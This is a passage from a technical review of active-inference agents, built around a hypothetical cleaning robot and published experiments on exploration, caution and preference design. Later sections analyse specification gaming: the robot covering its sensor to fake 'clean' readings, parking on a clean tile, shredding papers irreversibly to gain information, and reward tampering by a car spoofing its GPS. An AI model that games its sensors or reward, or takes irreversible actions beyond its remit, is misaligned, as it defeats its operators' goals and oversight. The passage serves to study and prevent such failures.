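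Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the extra factors to produce expected free energy. Their proof shows that an agent can plan this way using standard inference methods, but not that it has to, so it does not settle the objection of Millidge and colleagues. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) starts with information gain and adds costs or constraints to describe expected free energy, treating preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. An operator who thinks of it this way will be less surprised when a robot with no preferences switches on lamps to gain information.

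Nuijten and colleagues compared five planners over 200 episodes in each of two small mazes. In the T-maze, a reward lies in one of two arms, and a cue in a side location shows which. The Reactivity Maze also has a hidden goal and a cue, but its transitions can be random. The agent controls a setting that determines how reliably its moves work, and a failed move puts it in a safe end state worth 0.33. The right goal is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Reaching either with full control requires choosing each move based on the current position.

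| Planner | T-maze: found reward | T-maze: visited cue | Reactivity Maze: reached goal | Reactivity Maze: ended safe | Reactivity Maze: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +0.33 |
| KL control with entropy correction | 52% | 0% | 17% | 64% | +0.18 |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 100% | 61% | 21% | +0.56 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% | 94% | 6% | +0.96 |
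| Inference with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | +1.00 |

KL control uses the preference distribution but none of the epistemic priors. The entropy correction is an earlier remedy for wishful thinking. Agents using either objective never visited the cue, so in the T-maze they were guessing. Agents using standard expected free energy did well in the T-maze but visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes in the Reactivity Maze. Standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions, so it undervalues a cue that would let the agent decide later, just as the robot undervalued the lift.

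An agent can seek information without an information term in its objective. In the T-maze, a utility maximiser that could plan to follow the cue would also visit it, because that raises its chance of the reward from a half to one. Such an agent gathers information when it expects to use it, and it has no reason to prefer unreliable shampoo. For an operator who wants the best outcome, expected log-preference combined with plans that respond to observations looks like the better starting point, if the agent has enough computing power.

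The information term can also make little difference. A third test used a partly visible grid world in which the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The planner with epistemic priors and the one with the entropy correction each succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. The key and door came into view as the agent moved about, so it did not need to seek out a cue.

### Does the objective make an agent cautious?

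Da Costa and colleagues argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that expected free energy makes agents risk-averse in the everyday sense. The penalty for a given chance of an outcome grows without limit as the probability that the agent's preferences assign to that outcome approaches zero, while the penalty for ignoring some preferred outcomes is comparatively small. The agent should therefore avoid policies that could end in disaster, even when their expected payoff is no worse than that of safer policies. Da Costa and colleagues consider this crucial in applications such as robot-assisted surgery.

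Expected free energy does penalise policies that risk a disaster. Suppose an operator assigns the disaster a preferred probability of one in a million and the only other outcome the rest. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of disaster then gets a penalty of 1.06, while a safe policy gets almost none. A utility maximiser with the same log-preferences would give the dangerous policy a penalty of 1.38. The difference of 0.325 comes from the entropy term, which reduces the penalty when it is uncertain whether the disaster will happen. When outcomes are fully visible, the two rules differ only in this term, so with the same preferences expected free energy is never more cautious than utility maximisation about an uncertain disaster.

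Da Costa and colleagues use another T-maze as their illustration. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000, and the agent does not know which is which. It can either visit a cue at the bottom, which pays nothing, and then collect $1,000 for certain, or try an upper arm straight away and then move to, or stay in, the paying one, for a total of either $2,000 or nothing. They say that an active-inference agent visits the cue, and that an agent maximising reward plus information gain can't distinguish the two options.

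With the paper's stated log-preferences of 1,000, −1,000 and 0, expected free energy also gives the gamble and the cue the same score. Both have an average log-preference of zero on the first move. Both leave two equally likely possibilities for where the money is, so their entropy is the same. Both also reveal the answer without ambiguity, and the second move goes to the paying arm in either case. The caution in the example therefore does not follow from the formula.

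According to the paper, changing the loss to 1,001 would make the reward maximiser visit the cue too, but nobody can say whether 1,001 or 1,005 is the right figure. The active-inference agent needs the same adjustment to break its tie, so its operator must also decide which figure is right.

When preferences come from a list of losses, expected free energy can favour the gamble outright. In the earlier table of four outcomes for the office floor, a clean floor had a loss of 0, a dusty one 3 and a torn carpet 10. Suppose one policy always leaves the floor dusty, and another leaves it clean 70 per cent of the time and tears the carpet the other 30 per cent. Both have an expected loss of 3, and a cautious person would put up with the dust. The agent gambles, because the gamble has the lower expected free energy, 1.59 against 2.21. It would keep gambling until the chance of a torn carpet was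 almost 40 per cent. To make it cautious, the operator has to give the torn carpet a much larger loss, and the same change works equally well for a utility maximiser.

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues call expected free energy a "conservative bound" on expected utility plus information gain, and say that its split into risk and ambiguity has implications for AI safety. The bound means that risk plus ambiguity is never lower than the score based on expected utility and information gain. It does not guarantee that the agent will reject a gamble.

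An agent's caution in a test can also depend more on the test than on the planning objective. In the simulations by Nuijten and colleagues, the KL control agent looked cautious in the Reactivity Maze, where it ended in the safe state every time. In the T-maze, which has no safe state, an agent with the same objective went straight to an arm and chose the wrong one about half the time.

Avoiding ambiguity can make an agent look cautious in another way. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks under the lamp because that is where they can see. A robot that is equally good at cleaning two dirty rooms will choose the one where its sensor works better. This keeps it out of dark rooms, but the choice doesn't take into account how much damage the robot could do in either room.

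Any caution the risk term provides covers only outcomes that the operator marked as improbable and the model can foresee. Suppose the operator sets the preference for a stained carpet at 0.001, and the robot's model predicts that a new shampoo will stain one carpet in a thousand. The shampoo's risk score is then zero, the best possible. If the shampoo actually stains one wool carpet in five, the correct score is 0.88, but the robot will use it on wool until it learns otherwise, because it plans with its model.

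The robot's choices also depend on how the operator categorises outcomes. If "bad" covers both a small stain and a flooded office, the robot penalises them equally. It will therefore choose a policy that floods the office one time in a hundred over one that leaves a stain one time in fifty, provided "good" has a preferred probability of at least 0.99.

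## Setting how strong preferences are and how much the agent explores

After writing a preference distribution and choosing a planning objective, an operator still has to decide how heavily to weigh preferences against information gain. An agent that gives preferences too little weight investigates things nobody asked about, while one that gives them too much may never discover that its model is wrong. The evidence comes from a simulation in a nine-square grid, an experiment with neural networks and simple images, and two theorems with small tests. The office examples in this section are calculated.

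### Strength, curiosity and precision

With a preference of 0.9 for the reading "clean", the cleaning robot vacuums a room it knows nothing about, because vacuuming has a lower score (0.325) than using the lamp (0.511). If the operator finds the robot too fussy and lowers the preference to 0.84, vacuuming scores 0.340 and the lamp 0.310, so the robot inspects the floor instead of cleaning it. The switch happens at a preference of about 0.85, which the operator could find only by computing the scores.

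A designer can also adjust the balance directly by multiplying the information gain by a number, which *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) calls the curiosity coefficient. When the coefficient is 1, the score is ordinary expected free energy. With the preference back at 0.9, the robot vacuums if the coefficient is below 1.27 and inspects if it is above.

If the preferences come from a list of losses, doubling the inverse temperature β changes the ranking of policies in the same way as halving the curiosity coefficient. An operator who converts the losses from euros to cents without adjusting β therefore reduces the weight of curiosity relative to the losses by a factor of 100.

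Precision multiplies the whole score, so it never changes which policy scores best. Raising precision in a robot that inspects too much only makes it inspect more consistently.

### Hard and soft preferences, with and without a route

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of the preferences affects behaviour. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. Moves always worked, but the agents had to learn where each one led. Each episode had five time steps, allowing four moves. Of the 256 possible policies, only the six that combine two moves right with two moves down reach the goal.

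The experiment compared four kinds of preference. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it over the grid according to distance from the target. Either can target the final goal at every step, or the designer can set a separate distribution for each step, with intermediate goals that mark out a route, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. They trained ten agents with each kind of preference for 200 episodes.

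| Preferences | Success over the 200 episodes | Share of time on the goal square |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the 8th | – |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with several episodes below 100% after the 17th | – |
| Hard, final goal only | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes | 14.2% |
| Soft, final goal only | Deeper drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes | 15% |

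The figures in the last column come from a chart of how often the agents occupied each square, counted over all time steps, so they are not success rates. An agent that takes four moves to reach the goal can only be there at the fifth and last step, so even a perfect agent would be on the goal square for only 20 per cent of the time steps. If this reading is right, the agents with soft preferences reached the goal in about 75 per cent of episodes and those with hard preferences in about 71 per cent.

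That difference is too small to justify recommending soft preferences, since there were only ten agents of each kind and one grid. Intermediate goals have a much clearer effect. They make the task easier because the designer has already worked out the route, and the agent only has to learn to follow it.

Soft preferences worked less well with a route. When the result of every move is certain, no policy can produce a spread-out distribution of positions, so none could match the soft preferences. The risk of all the policies settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between those that reached the goal and those that failed.

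### Why an untried policy can look better than a familiar one

The drop around episode 50 is odd because the agents had already learned to reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues attribute it to the effect described earlier, in which vague predictions about a rarely tried policy give it a low risk.

Take a single step with the same hard preference as before, 0.92 for the goal square and 0.01 for each of the others. An untried policy might lead to any of the nine squares with equal probability, while a familiar one reaches the goal 40 per cent of the time and otherwise ends on one particular wrong square. Their risks are

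untried: 1/9 × ln(0.111 / 0.92) + 8/9 × ln(0.111 / 0.01) = 1.91

familiar: 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.92) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.01) = 2.12

The agent chooses the untried policy, although it predicts that this policy will succeed only 11 per cent of the time. For the agent to choose the familiar policy instead, that policy would have to reach the goal about 45 per cent of the time.

The agent rejects the familiar policy because it knows where that policy fails. If the failures were spread evenly over all eight wrong squares, the policy's risk would drop to 0.88, even with the same 40 per cent success rate. The entropy term causes this, as it did with the unreliable shampoo. A utility maximiser with the same log-preferences would choose the familiar policy, because its expected log-preference is −2.80, against −4.10 for the other policy.

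This also fits the timing of the drop. In the agents without intermediate goals, risk rose over roughly the first 60 episodes and then levelled off. As the agents learned where their usual policies led, their predictions for those policies became sharper and the policies' risk rose, while their predictions for neglected policies stayed vague. This learning made the agents temporarily worse at the task.

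Trying a neglected policy teaches the agent where it leads, and for some agents the probabilities of the failing policies declined from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms that reward learning about the model. Deleting those terms would therefore not stop such an agent from exploring, but multiplying the full information gain by a curiosity coefficient of zero would, because that leaves only the expected log-preference.

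Torresan and colleagues suggest soft preferences as a way to limit the effect, but the arithmetic supports this only when preferences fall steeply with distance from the goal. Suppose the preferred probability halves with each square of distance. Over four steps, a policy that is certain to reach the goal has a risk of 8.6, and one with uniform predictions has a risk of 1.2. That gap of 7.4 is wider than the 6.3 under the hard preference, because a flat prediction is closer to a flat preference. If the probability falls tenfold with each square, the gap narrows to 4.2. Merely flattening the preferences therefore makes the problem worse. In the simulation, too, the agents with soft preferences had the deeper drop.

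### How the action rule hid planning errors

The agents without intermediate goals often rated a policy that failed above one that reached the goal, but most of them still reached the goal in most episodes. Two other parts of the choice rule reduced the effect of these wrong ratings.

The first is a term for how well each policy explains the agent's observations. These agents had no record of their past actions, so they had to infer which policy they were following. Vague policies scored badly on this term, which lowered their probabilities, though not always enough.

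The agents also chose the first action with the largest total probability across all policies, rather than following their most probable policy. Suppose each of the six successful policies has a probability of 0.05, and a failing policy that starts by going up has 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is spread evenly over the four first moves. The failing policy is the most probable one, but the totals are 0.30 for right, 0.30 for down, 0.25 for up and 0.15 for left, so the agent makes a correct first move.

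If the failing policy's probability rises to 0.16 and the remainder falls by the same amount, "up" totals 0.295, against 0.285 each for "right" and "down", and the agent goes the wrong way. An operator who watched only the agent's moves would have seen no fault before that point. Torresan and colleagues found that the probability of wrong moves in individual agents rose and fell in cycles and occasionally slightly exceeded that of correct moves. Only the agents with hard intermediate goals had a successful policy that was best on both parts of the score.

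A run of successes is therefore weak evidence that the agent ranks its policies correctly. To test the ranking, the operator would also have to log the policy scores and check whether the top-ranked policy would have worked.

### Following a route or learning the building

Agents with intermediate goals were the most obedient, but Torresan and colleagues found that these agents learned less about how the grid worked, because they settled on one of the six successful policies and repeated it. Agents with only a final goal made more mistakes, but between them they discovered all six paths, and their transition tables were more accurate. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could make the final-goal agents more robust if something blocked a path, but they did not test it.

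An operator who writes a route for the cleaning robot would face the same trade-off. The robot will be easy to predict as long as the corridor is open. If someone leaves a cabinet across it, the robot has hardly any experience of the other corridors and still prefers to be in the square behind the cabinet at step three. The operator could let the robot learn the building and add the route once its tables are accurate, but the experiment did not include this combination.

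The trade-off also occurs without intermediate goals. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) tested agents on a task that involved moving shapes around an image. They found that an agent taking random actions learned to predict its environment very well but could not do the task. An agent that maximised reward did the task but learned a poor model of the environment, because it kept collecting the same kind of experience.

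### How much curiosity is enough

If some exploration is necessary, an operator needs to know how much. Li and colleagues prove two results about agents that trade information gain against expected cost, using a rule from their earlier framework, *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026). Both require "sufficient curiosity", which means that the coefficient is at least

the smallest value, over the available actions, of expected cost / information gain

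For at least one action, the weighted information gain must make up for how far the expected outcomes fall short of the agent's preferences. Otherwise the agent can keep choosing actions whose outcomes fall little short of them but from which it learns nothing.

Suppose the cleaning robot has to learn the condition of a floor. A "clean" reading carries no penalty, and a "dirty" one carries a penalty of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. Using the lamp has an expected penalty of 1.10 and an information gain of 0.693, so the theorem requires a curiosity coefficient of at least 1.58. But the robot switches from vacuuming to inspecting at 1.27. A coefficient large enough to satisfy the theorem therefore makes the robot inspect the floor when the operator just wants it vacuumed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may be stricter than necessary.

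The first theorem concerns learning. It assumes a fixed list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and bounds the number of steps the agent needs before the wrong ones have little probability left:

steps ≥ (curiosity × initial uncertainty) / (gap × tolerated error)

The proof applies this bound to the average over the run. With two equally likely hypotheses, a coefficient of 1.58, a gap of 0.2 and a tolerated error of 5 per cent, the bound gives 110 steps. Doubling the coefficient doubles the number of steps, because a more curious agent may spend its time on queries that serve its preferences poorly.

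The "gap" in this formula is how much more cost the wrong hypotheses predict, on average, than the true one. The theorem requires the gap to be positive, so its guarantee covers an agent whose mistakes are pessimistic, but not one that predicts too little cost because it wrongly believes a harsh shampoo is harmless. In a small simulation, Li and colleagues found that learning stalled when the gap was negative.

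The second theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall from the best possible outcomes, when the unknown function is smooth and the agent may use a stand-in for the operator's true goal. One term in the bound grows with curiosity, and another adds up the largest possible difference between the stand-in and the true goal at each step. If that difference is always 0.1, it adds 20 to the bound over 200 steps, and more curiosity does not reduce it. In a test on allocating energy in a power grid, a constant error in the stand-in made regret grow roughly linearly. An operator whose preference distribution is wrong should expect the same, unless something leads the agent or the operator to correct it.

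In a one-dimensional test, Li and colleagues tried coefficients of 6, 3, 1 and 0.3, and the smallest gave the least regret. In another simulation, an agent had to locate the source of a chemical plume without overloading its sensor, and it needed a larger coefficient when the sensor readings carried less information about the source. Li and colleagues advise starting with a moderate value, raising it only while the information term stays very small, and stopping when further increases no longer reduce the error. This advice is sensible when the operator can repeat the task safely. The guarantees weaken when the model is wrong, the world changes or the agent sees only part of it, and at least one of these conditions is likely in an ordinary office.

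### When the information term stops exploration

A designer who uses neural networks has to estimate information gain, and a poor estimate can reverse its effect. Champion and colleagues built agents for a task in which each image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, and the agent must move squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. One network inferred hidden states from the image, another predicted the next state, and a third learned the score of each action.

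In one experiment, researchers trained some agents with several versions of expected free energy and others with reward alone. In 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement-learning agent collected a total reward of about 50,000, and agents acting at random ended at about −7,000. The only active-inference agents that solved the task were those that maximised reward without any information gain, and even those failed when they drew their actions from a softmax.

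The agent with the main version of expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. Its score added the KL divergence between the state it predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image, whereas the standard formula subtracts information gain. An action therefore scored worse the more the next image changed the agent's beliefs. The agent could keep the divergence small by repeating one action until it predicted the result well. "Down" was the best action to repeat because it earned zero reward on average, whereas the agent lost a point if it never reached the bottom edge.

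Champion and colleagues also trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added a fraction of the information term. Adding even 1 per cent of the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected. It would therefore be wise to test small changes to this setting as carefully as large ones.

They then added a network for choosing actions, to make a complete deep active-inference agent. Most of the fifteen variants crashed with numerical errors. The one that did not crash used only reward and did no better than chance.

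The journal version, *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024), still describes the right form of the information term as an open question. It comes from the same line of work, so it is not an independent replication. Champion and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier successes, including an agent that Fountas and colleagues (2020) trained in a simulated animal-testing environment. Their results are good evidence against this way of estimating information gain, but weaker evidence about agents with small, exact tables, which did seek out useful cues in the mazes described earlier.

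### Asking a person and finding out by trial

Information gain is useful to an operator when the agent can get the information easily and act on it. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a stack of papers beside a bin and assigns equal probability to their being rubbish and to someone needing them. It can leave them, ask, or shred them and see whether anyone complains. The operator has written a preference about complaints but none about which answer the robot gets if it asks, so some of these scores are below zero.

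| Preference for "no complaint" | Leave | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer wrong one time in ten | Shred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.588 | −0.263 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | −0.182 | 0.143 | 0.020 |

In the first row, the robot asks even if the answer is not fully reliable, and it leaves the papers alone if nobody is there to ask. In the second row, where the preference is weaker, it still asks a person who is always right. But if the person is wrong one time in ten, the robot shreds the papers, because shredding is certain to settle the question. If nobody is there to ask, it shreds them whenever the preference for "no complaint" is below 0.8.

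No one told the robot to shred the papers, and it has no preference for harming the people who need them. Shredding and a reliable answer have the same information gain, 0.693, and expected free energy has no separate term for whether an action can be undone. The agent counts irreversible harm only if its model predicts the later consequences and its plan is long enough to include them. With a preference of 0.6, the robot would leave the papers alone only if a complaint lasted for at least four steps of the plan.

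Asking is also worthless to an agent that cannot use the answer. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) separates the drive to seek information from the ability to act on it, again using the Reactivity Maze. Visiting the cue takes a time step, and the agent then resumes from one of five squares at random. With full control over its moves, an agent that adapts to its new position can collect the full reward of 1. An agent that visits the cue and then follows a fixed sequence lands on the right square one time in five. Since a wrong square gives a reward of −1, its expected reward is −0.6, compared with 0.33 for going straight to the safe state, which it can never leave.

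Nuijten and de Vries found that agents needed both abilities to solve the maze reliably. The cleaning robot therefore needs a button for asking questions and plans that contain different actions for the answers "keep these" and "throw them away".

The agent can also ask what the operator wants. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds a third kind of information gain, about the model's structure, to those about hidden states and parameters. In its simulations, the agent already knows how a simple game works but not which responses count as correct. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the rule for correct responses and chooses the observations that best distinguish them. A robot could use the same method to choose the question from which it would learn most about its instructions. It could also choose a test that does damage, if the damage would better distinguish the hypotheses.

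According to the same work, the value of information depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed table from observations to actions can reproduce this kind of curiosity. The robot may shred a stack of papers on Monday and leave an identical one alone on Tuesday because it already has the information it was seeking. An operator who tests the robot only after it has learned its surroundings may therefore never see the exploratory behaviour that would return in a new building or with a new kind of paper.

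Turning curiosity down everywhere would also stop the robot from asking. It is safer to make the shredder unavailable to the robot until a person approves its use, keep the option to ask, and let the robot experiment where mistakes would do little harm.

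## Checking whether the preference can be met while the goal is missed

An operator who writes a preference over readings assumes that "clean" readings come from clean floors. The agent's score depends only on how often it expects each reading, so a policy that produces "clean" in some other way can score as well or better. The evidence for this problem comes from calculation and formal analysis, with some related tests on robot arms and language models.

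### Covering the sensor

Suppose the cleaning robot now has a perfect sensor, a preference of 0.95 for the reading "clean", and a room that it knows to be dirty. Vacuuming works 80 per cent of the time. The robot can also slide a white card over the sensor, which then reads "clean" whatever lies underneath. Neither policy involves any noise, so the score is just the risk:

vacuum: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) = 0.140

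cover: 1 × ln(1 / 0.95) = 0.051

The robot covers the sensor and the floor stays dirty.

The ambiguity term does not prevent this, because a covered sensor gives consistent readings. With the old cheap sensor, the term would even favour covering it with the card, because vacuuming would score 0.569 and covering would still score 0.051. The agent therefore avoids a sensor that flickers at random, which would score 1.52, but not one that is stuck on the same reading.

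Information gain favours vacuuming, but not by enough to make the robot choose it. The robot learns nothing from a covered sensor, whereas after vacuuming it learns from the sensor reading whether the vacuuming worked. This information gain is 0.500, and the 0.140 already includes it. Raising the curiosity coefficient above 1.18 would make the robot vacuum, but that threshold depends on the task and would rise to 1.75 if vacuuming worked only 60 per cent of the time.

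The robot vacuums rather than using the card if it expects vacuuming to work more than about 87 per cent of the time. An operator who tests it with a new brush may therefore see nothing wrong. The robot switches to the card months later, when the brush has worn down and the robot's tables reflect the lower success rate. Sharper preferences raise the threshold, which is 97.3 per cent for a preference of 0.99. A utility maximiser with the same log-preferences would use the card whenever vacuuming could fail at all, so the entropy term that led the robot to choose the unreliable shampoo makes it less ready to use the card here.

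The two scores differ only slightly, which can hide the problem from someone watching. If the robot draws its policy from a softmax at precision 1, it covers the sensor 52 per cent of the time and vacuums the rest of the time, so the operator may blame the vacuum. At precision 16, it covers the sensor 80 per cent of the time.

### Moving the preference to the floor

The obvious remedy is to assign the 0.95 to a clean floor instead of a "clean" reading. The table compares the scores, again assuming a perfect sensor and a room that is certainly dirty.

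| Policy | Preference over readings | Preference over the floor, accurate model | Preference over the floor, model that mistakes covering for cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Cover the sensor | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 |

In the middle column the robot vacuums, because it predicts that the floor under the card will still be dirty. To predict this, its model needs a hidden state for whether the card is in place, and an observation table in which a covered sensor reads "clean" over any floor. That reading is then equally likely whether the floor is clean or dirty, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's estimate of the floor unchanged.

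A model without that extra state can explain a "clean" reading only by a clean floor. Suppose a robot with this model learns by counting, and starts with one count for "covering leaves the floor clean" and one for "covering leaves it dirty". If the card slips over the sensor four times by accident, the robot counts four successes. It now predicts that covering leaves the floor clean five times in six, which scores 0.091, and it stops vacuuming dirty floors. The robot is following the operator's preference, which is correct, but its transition table is wrong.

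An agent can be protected against such errors by planning for the worst of the models it considers plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define a reinforcement learner that keeps its most probable models until they make up a chosen share of its belief, then picks the policy whose worst result among them is best. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the model in which the card cleans the floor and 0.1 to the one in which it only blinds the sensor. An ordinary agent averages the two, scores covering the sensor at 0.021, and covers it. A pessimistic agent set to 95 per cent has to keep both models, so it scores covering at 2.996, the worse of the two results, and vacuums instead. At 80 per cent it would drop the second model, which is the correct one, and cover the sensor.

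Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have specified that event. The agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the exact calculation is intractable.

Even with an accurate model, a robot whose preference is over the floor can have a reason to use the card. Suppose it has the cheap sensor again and can vacuum with the card on or off. The floor is equally likely to end up clean either way, so the risk is 0.140 in both cases. Ambiguity adds 0.325 with the card off, for a total of 0.465, and nothing with the card on, so the robot covers its sensor with the card before vacuuming.

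This happens because the two formulas for expected free energy, risk plus ambiguity and expected surprise minus information gain, can give different results when preferences are about states. With the second formula, applied to the floor's condition, vacuuming scores 0.392 with the card off and 0.640 with it on. The robot picks the lower score, so it leaves its sensor alone. An operator who moves preferences from readings to states should check which formula the software uses.

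### States that are not what the operator had in mind

The word "clean" in a model can mean something narrower than the operator intended. If the hidden state is the condition of the floor under the robot, the robot can find a clean tile and park there. Parking scores 0.051, which is better than vacuuming, even with the sensor uncovered and reading correctly. To prevent this, the preference has to cover the whole room, and the model has to track the parts the robot cannot currently see.

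A careful reader can find this mistake in a hand-built model. The states that a neural network learns are harder to check, and Mazzaglia and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they will match the states of the world. They also describe how a model trained to reproduce images pixel by pixel can miss small but important features, because these barely affect the error, and use its capacity for details such as the texture of a wall. Such a model seems likely to miss dust on a patterned carpet.

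Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a similar remedy, Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. They conclude that this works only if the reward function can correctly interpret those beliefs. Also, training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If the card never came off the robot's sensor and nobody complained, a learned model could treat "clean floor" and "covered sensor" as the same state and still predict every observation correctly. Occasional readings from a second sensor, or reports from a person, would encourage the model to distinguish the two states.

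Retraining can also break the link. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that hold the same belief but number the states differently, so one stores 90 per cent confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the operator attached the 0.95 to state 1 and an update made state 1 the dirty floor, the robot would act to keep floors dirty. After every update, the operator therefore has to check what each state represents, for instance by showing the model floors whose condition is known.

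### When the goal leaks into the agent's beliefs

A state preference and a belief about the state are both probability distributions over the same list of states. An agent that uses the preference as a belief will tend to conclude that it has already succeeded.

Suppose a programmer enters the preference of 0.95 for a clean floor as the robot's starting probability for each room. The cheap sensor then reads "dirty". With even starting odds, the robot would put the chance of a clean floor at 10 per cent. Now it arrives at

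0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

so it considers the floor probably clean in spite of the reading. The risk of leaving the room as it is drops from 2.38 to 0.37. A stronger preference makes the robot more complacent, because at 0.99 the same "dirty" reading leaves it 92 per cent sure that the floor is clean.

The standard planner avoids this by using preferences only to score future outcomes. A common design for controlling robot arms does not. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, analyse a controller that minimises free energy from moment to moment, without planning, and places the goal in the prior over the current state. In the simplest case, once the robot has come to rest, its estimate of its position is

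estimate = (goal variance × reading + sensor variance × goal) / (goal variance + sensor variance)

If a robot is heading for a dock at 10 metres and a cabinet stops it at 4 metres, equal variances put its estimated position at 7 metres, halfway between the two. The estimate is accurate only when the robot has reached the dock.

The bias also affects anything the agent learns from that estimate. Baioumy and colleagues show that a controller learning its sensor's noise variance sets it to the squared gap between the reading and the estimate. In the example the gap is 3 metres, so the robot assigns a variance of 9 to a sensor that may be perfect. It then gives the sensor less weight and the goal more. If it keeps alternating between updating the estimate and the sensor variance, with the goal variance fixed at 1, its estimate settles at 9.83 metres, which is 17 centimetres from the dock, although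 the robot is actually 6 metres away.

This controller keeps driving the robot even when its estimate is close to the goal, because it acts to bring the sensor reading into line with that false estimate. If an obstacle blocks the way, the command to the motors grows until they reach their limit, as Baioumy and colleagues demonstrated in simulation and on a real arm. This is undesirable in a robot that works near people. The gap between reading and estimate also causes false alarms in systems that use it to detect broken sensors.

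Baioumy and colleagues' remedy for the bias is to move the goal from the prior over states to the distribution over actions. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) introduced the idea and reported more accurate state estimates. The 2022 paper reported better performance than the standard controller on a simulated two-joint arm and a real seven-joint arm. Baioumy and colleagues stress that the bias comes from a design choice and is not inherent in active inference. An operator can test any agent for this bias by giving the agent a reading that contradicts the goal and checking whether a stronger preference changes what the agent infers.

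Some of the framework's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse preferences with beliefs. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of a textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, notes that the book describes preferences as beliefs that preferred states are more likely, and calls this an "optimism bias". Lundh, a psychologist, objects to reducing values to beliefs. For someone building a robot, the distinction determines whether a number goes in the table of preferences or in a table of beliefs.

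### The dark room

The case of the robot with the card over its sensor resembles an old puzzle about active inference. The framework grew out of the free-energy principle, according to which living things act to keep their sensory surprise low. Critics asked why an animal would not then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, gives what has become the standard reply, that surprise depends on what the agent's model predicts. An animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find a dark room very surprising and leave, while an animal adapted to caves will stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes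 the same point by distinguishing H(S), the entropy of sensory states, from H(S | m), their entropy given a model m. The model's predictions may be innate or learned.

When two psychologists, Sun and Firestone, later revived the objection, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that plans by minimising expected free energy acts curiously, and so leaves the dark. On this account, the first thing a person does in a dark room is turn on the light, because that resolves uncertainty.

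Both replies explain well enough why animals do not sit in the dark, but neither gives the robot a reason to uncover its sensor. The score already included curiosity when covering won by 0.051 to 0.140. The operator has also built into the robot's model a 95 per cent expectation of "clean" readings, and under the card the robot gets them all the time. By the standard reply's own reasoning, it should leave the card in place.

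The reply therefore concedes that minimising surprise does not supply a goal and that the model has to include one. In the dialogue, Thornton illustrates this with four imaginary robots that are supposed to film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, and none keeps filming after it sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third wanders off and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

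Friston answers that only one of the possible models has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark, the philosopher, replies that somebody first has to decide what job the robots are judged on and what period to average over. Friston maintains that the theory already defines the job as minimising free energy over time. That may be enough to explain why organisms persist, but it doesn't help someone who wants a football match filmed, because a camera with its lens cap on could have a very low average free energy if its model predicted darkness. Animals with such models die out through evolution, but a robot's operator has to notice that the lens cap is on.

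*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several worries, one of which is whether anyone can specify the situation that action is supposed to bring about. The operator has to specify that situation, and the framework's own standard of success is no substitute. According to *Active Inference*, an agent is successful if it learns and then maintains a consistent set of behaviours, whether or not it maximises reward, so a robot that covered its sensor every morning would meet the standard.

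### Reward tampering

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of failure wireheading or reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between agents that change the reward function itself and agents that corrupt the information the function receives, as the robot does with its card. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

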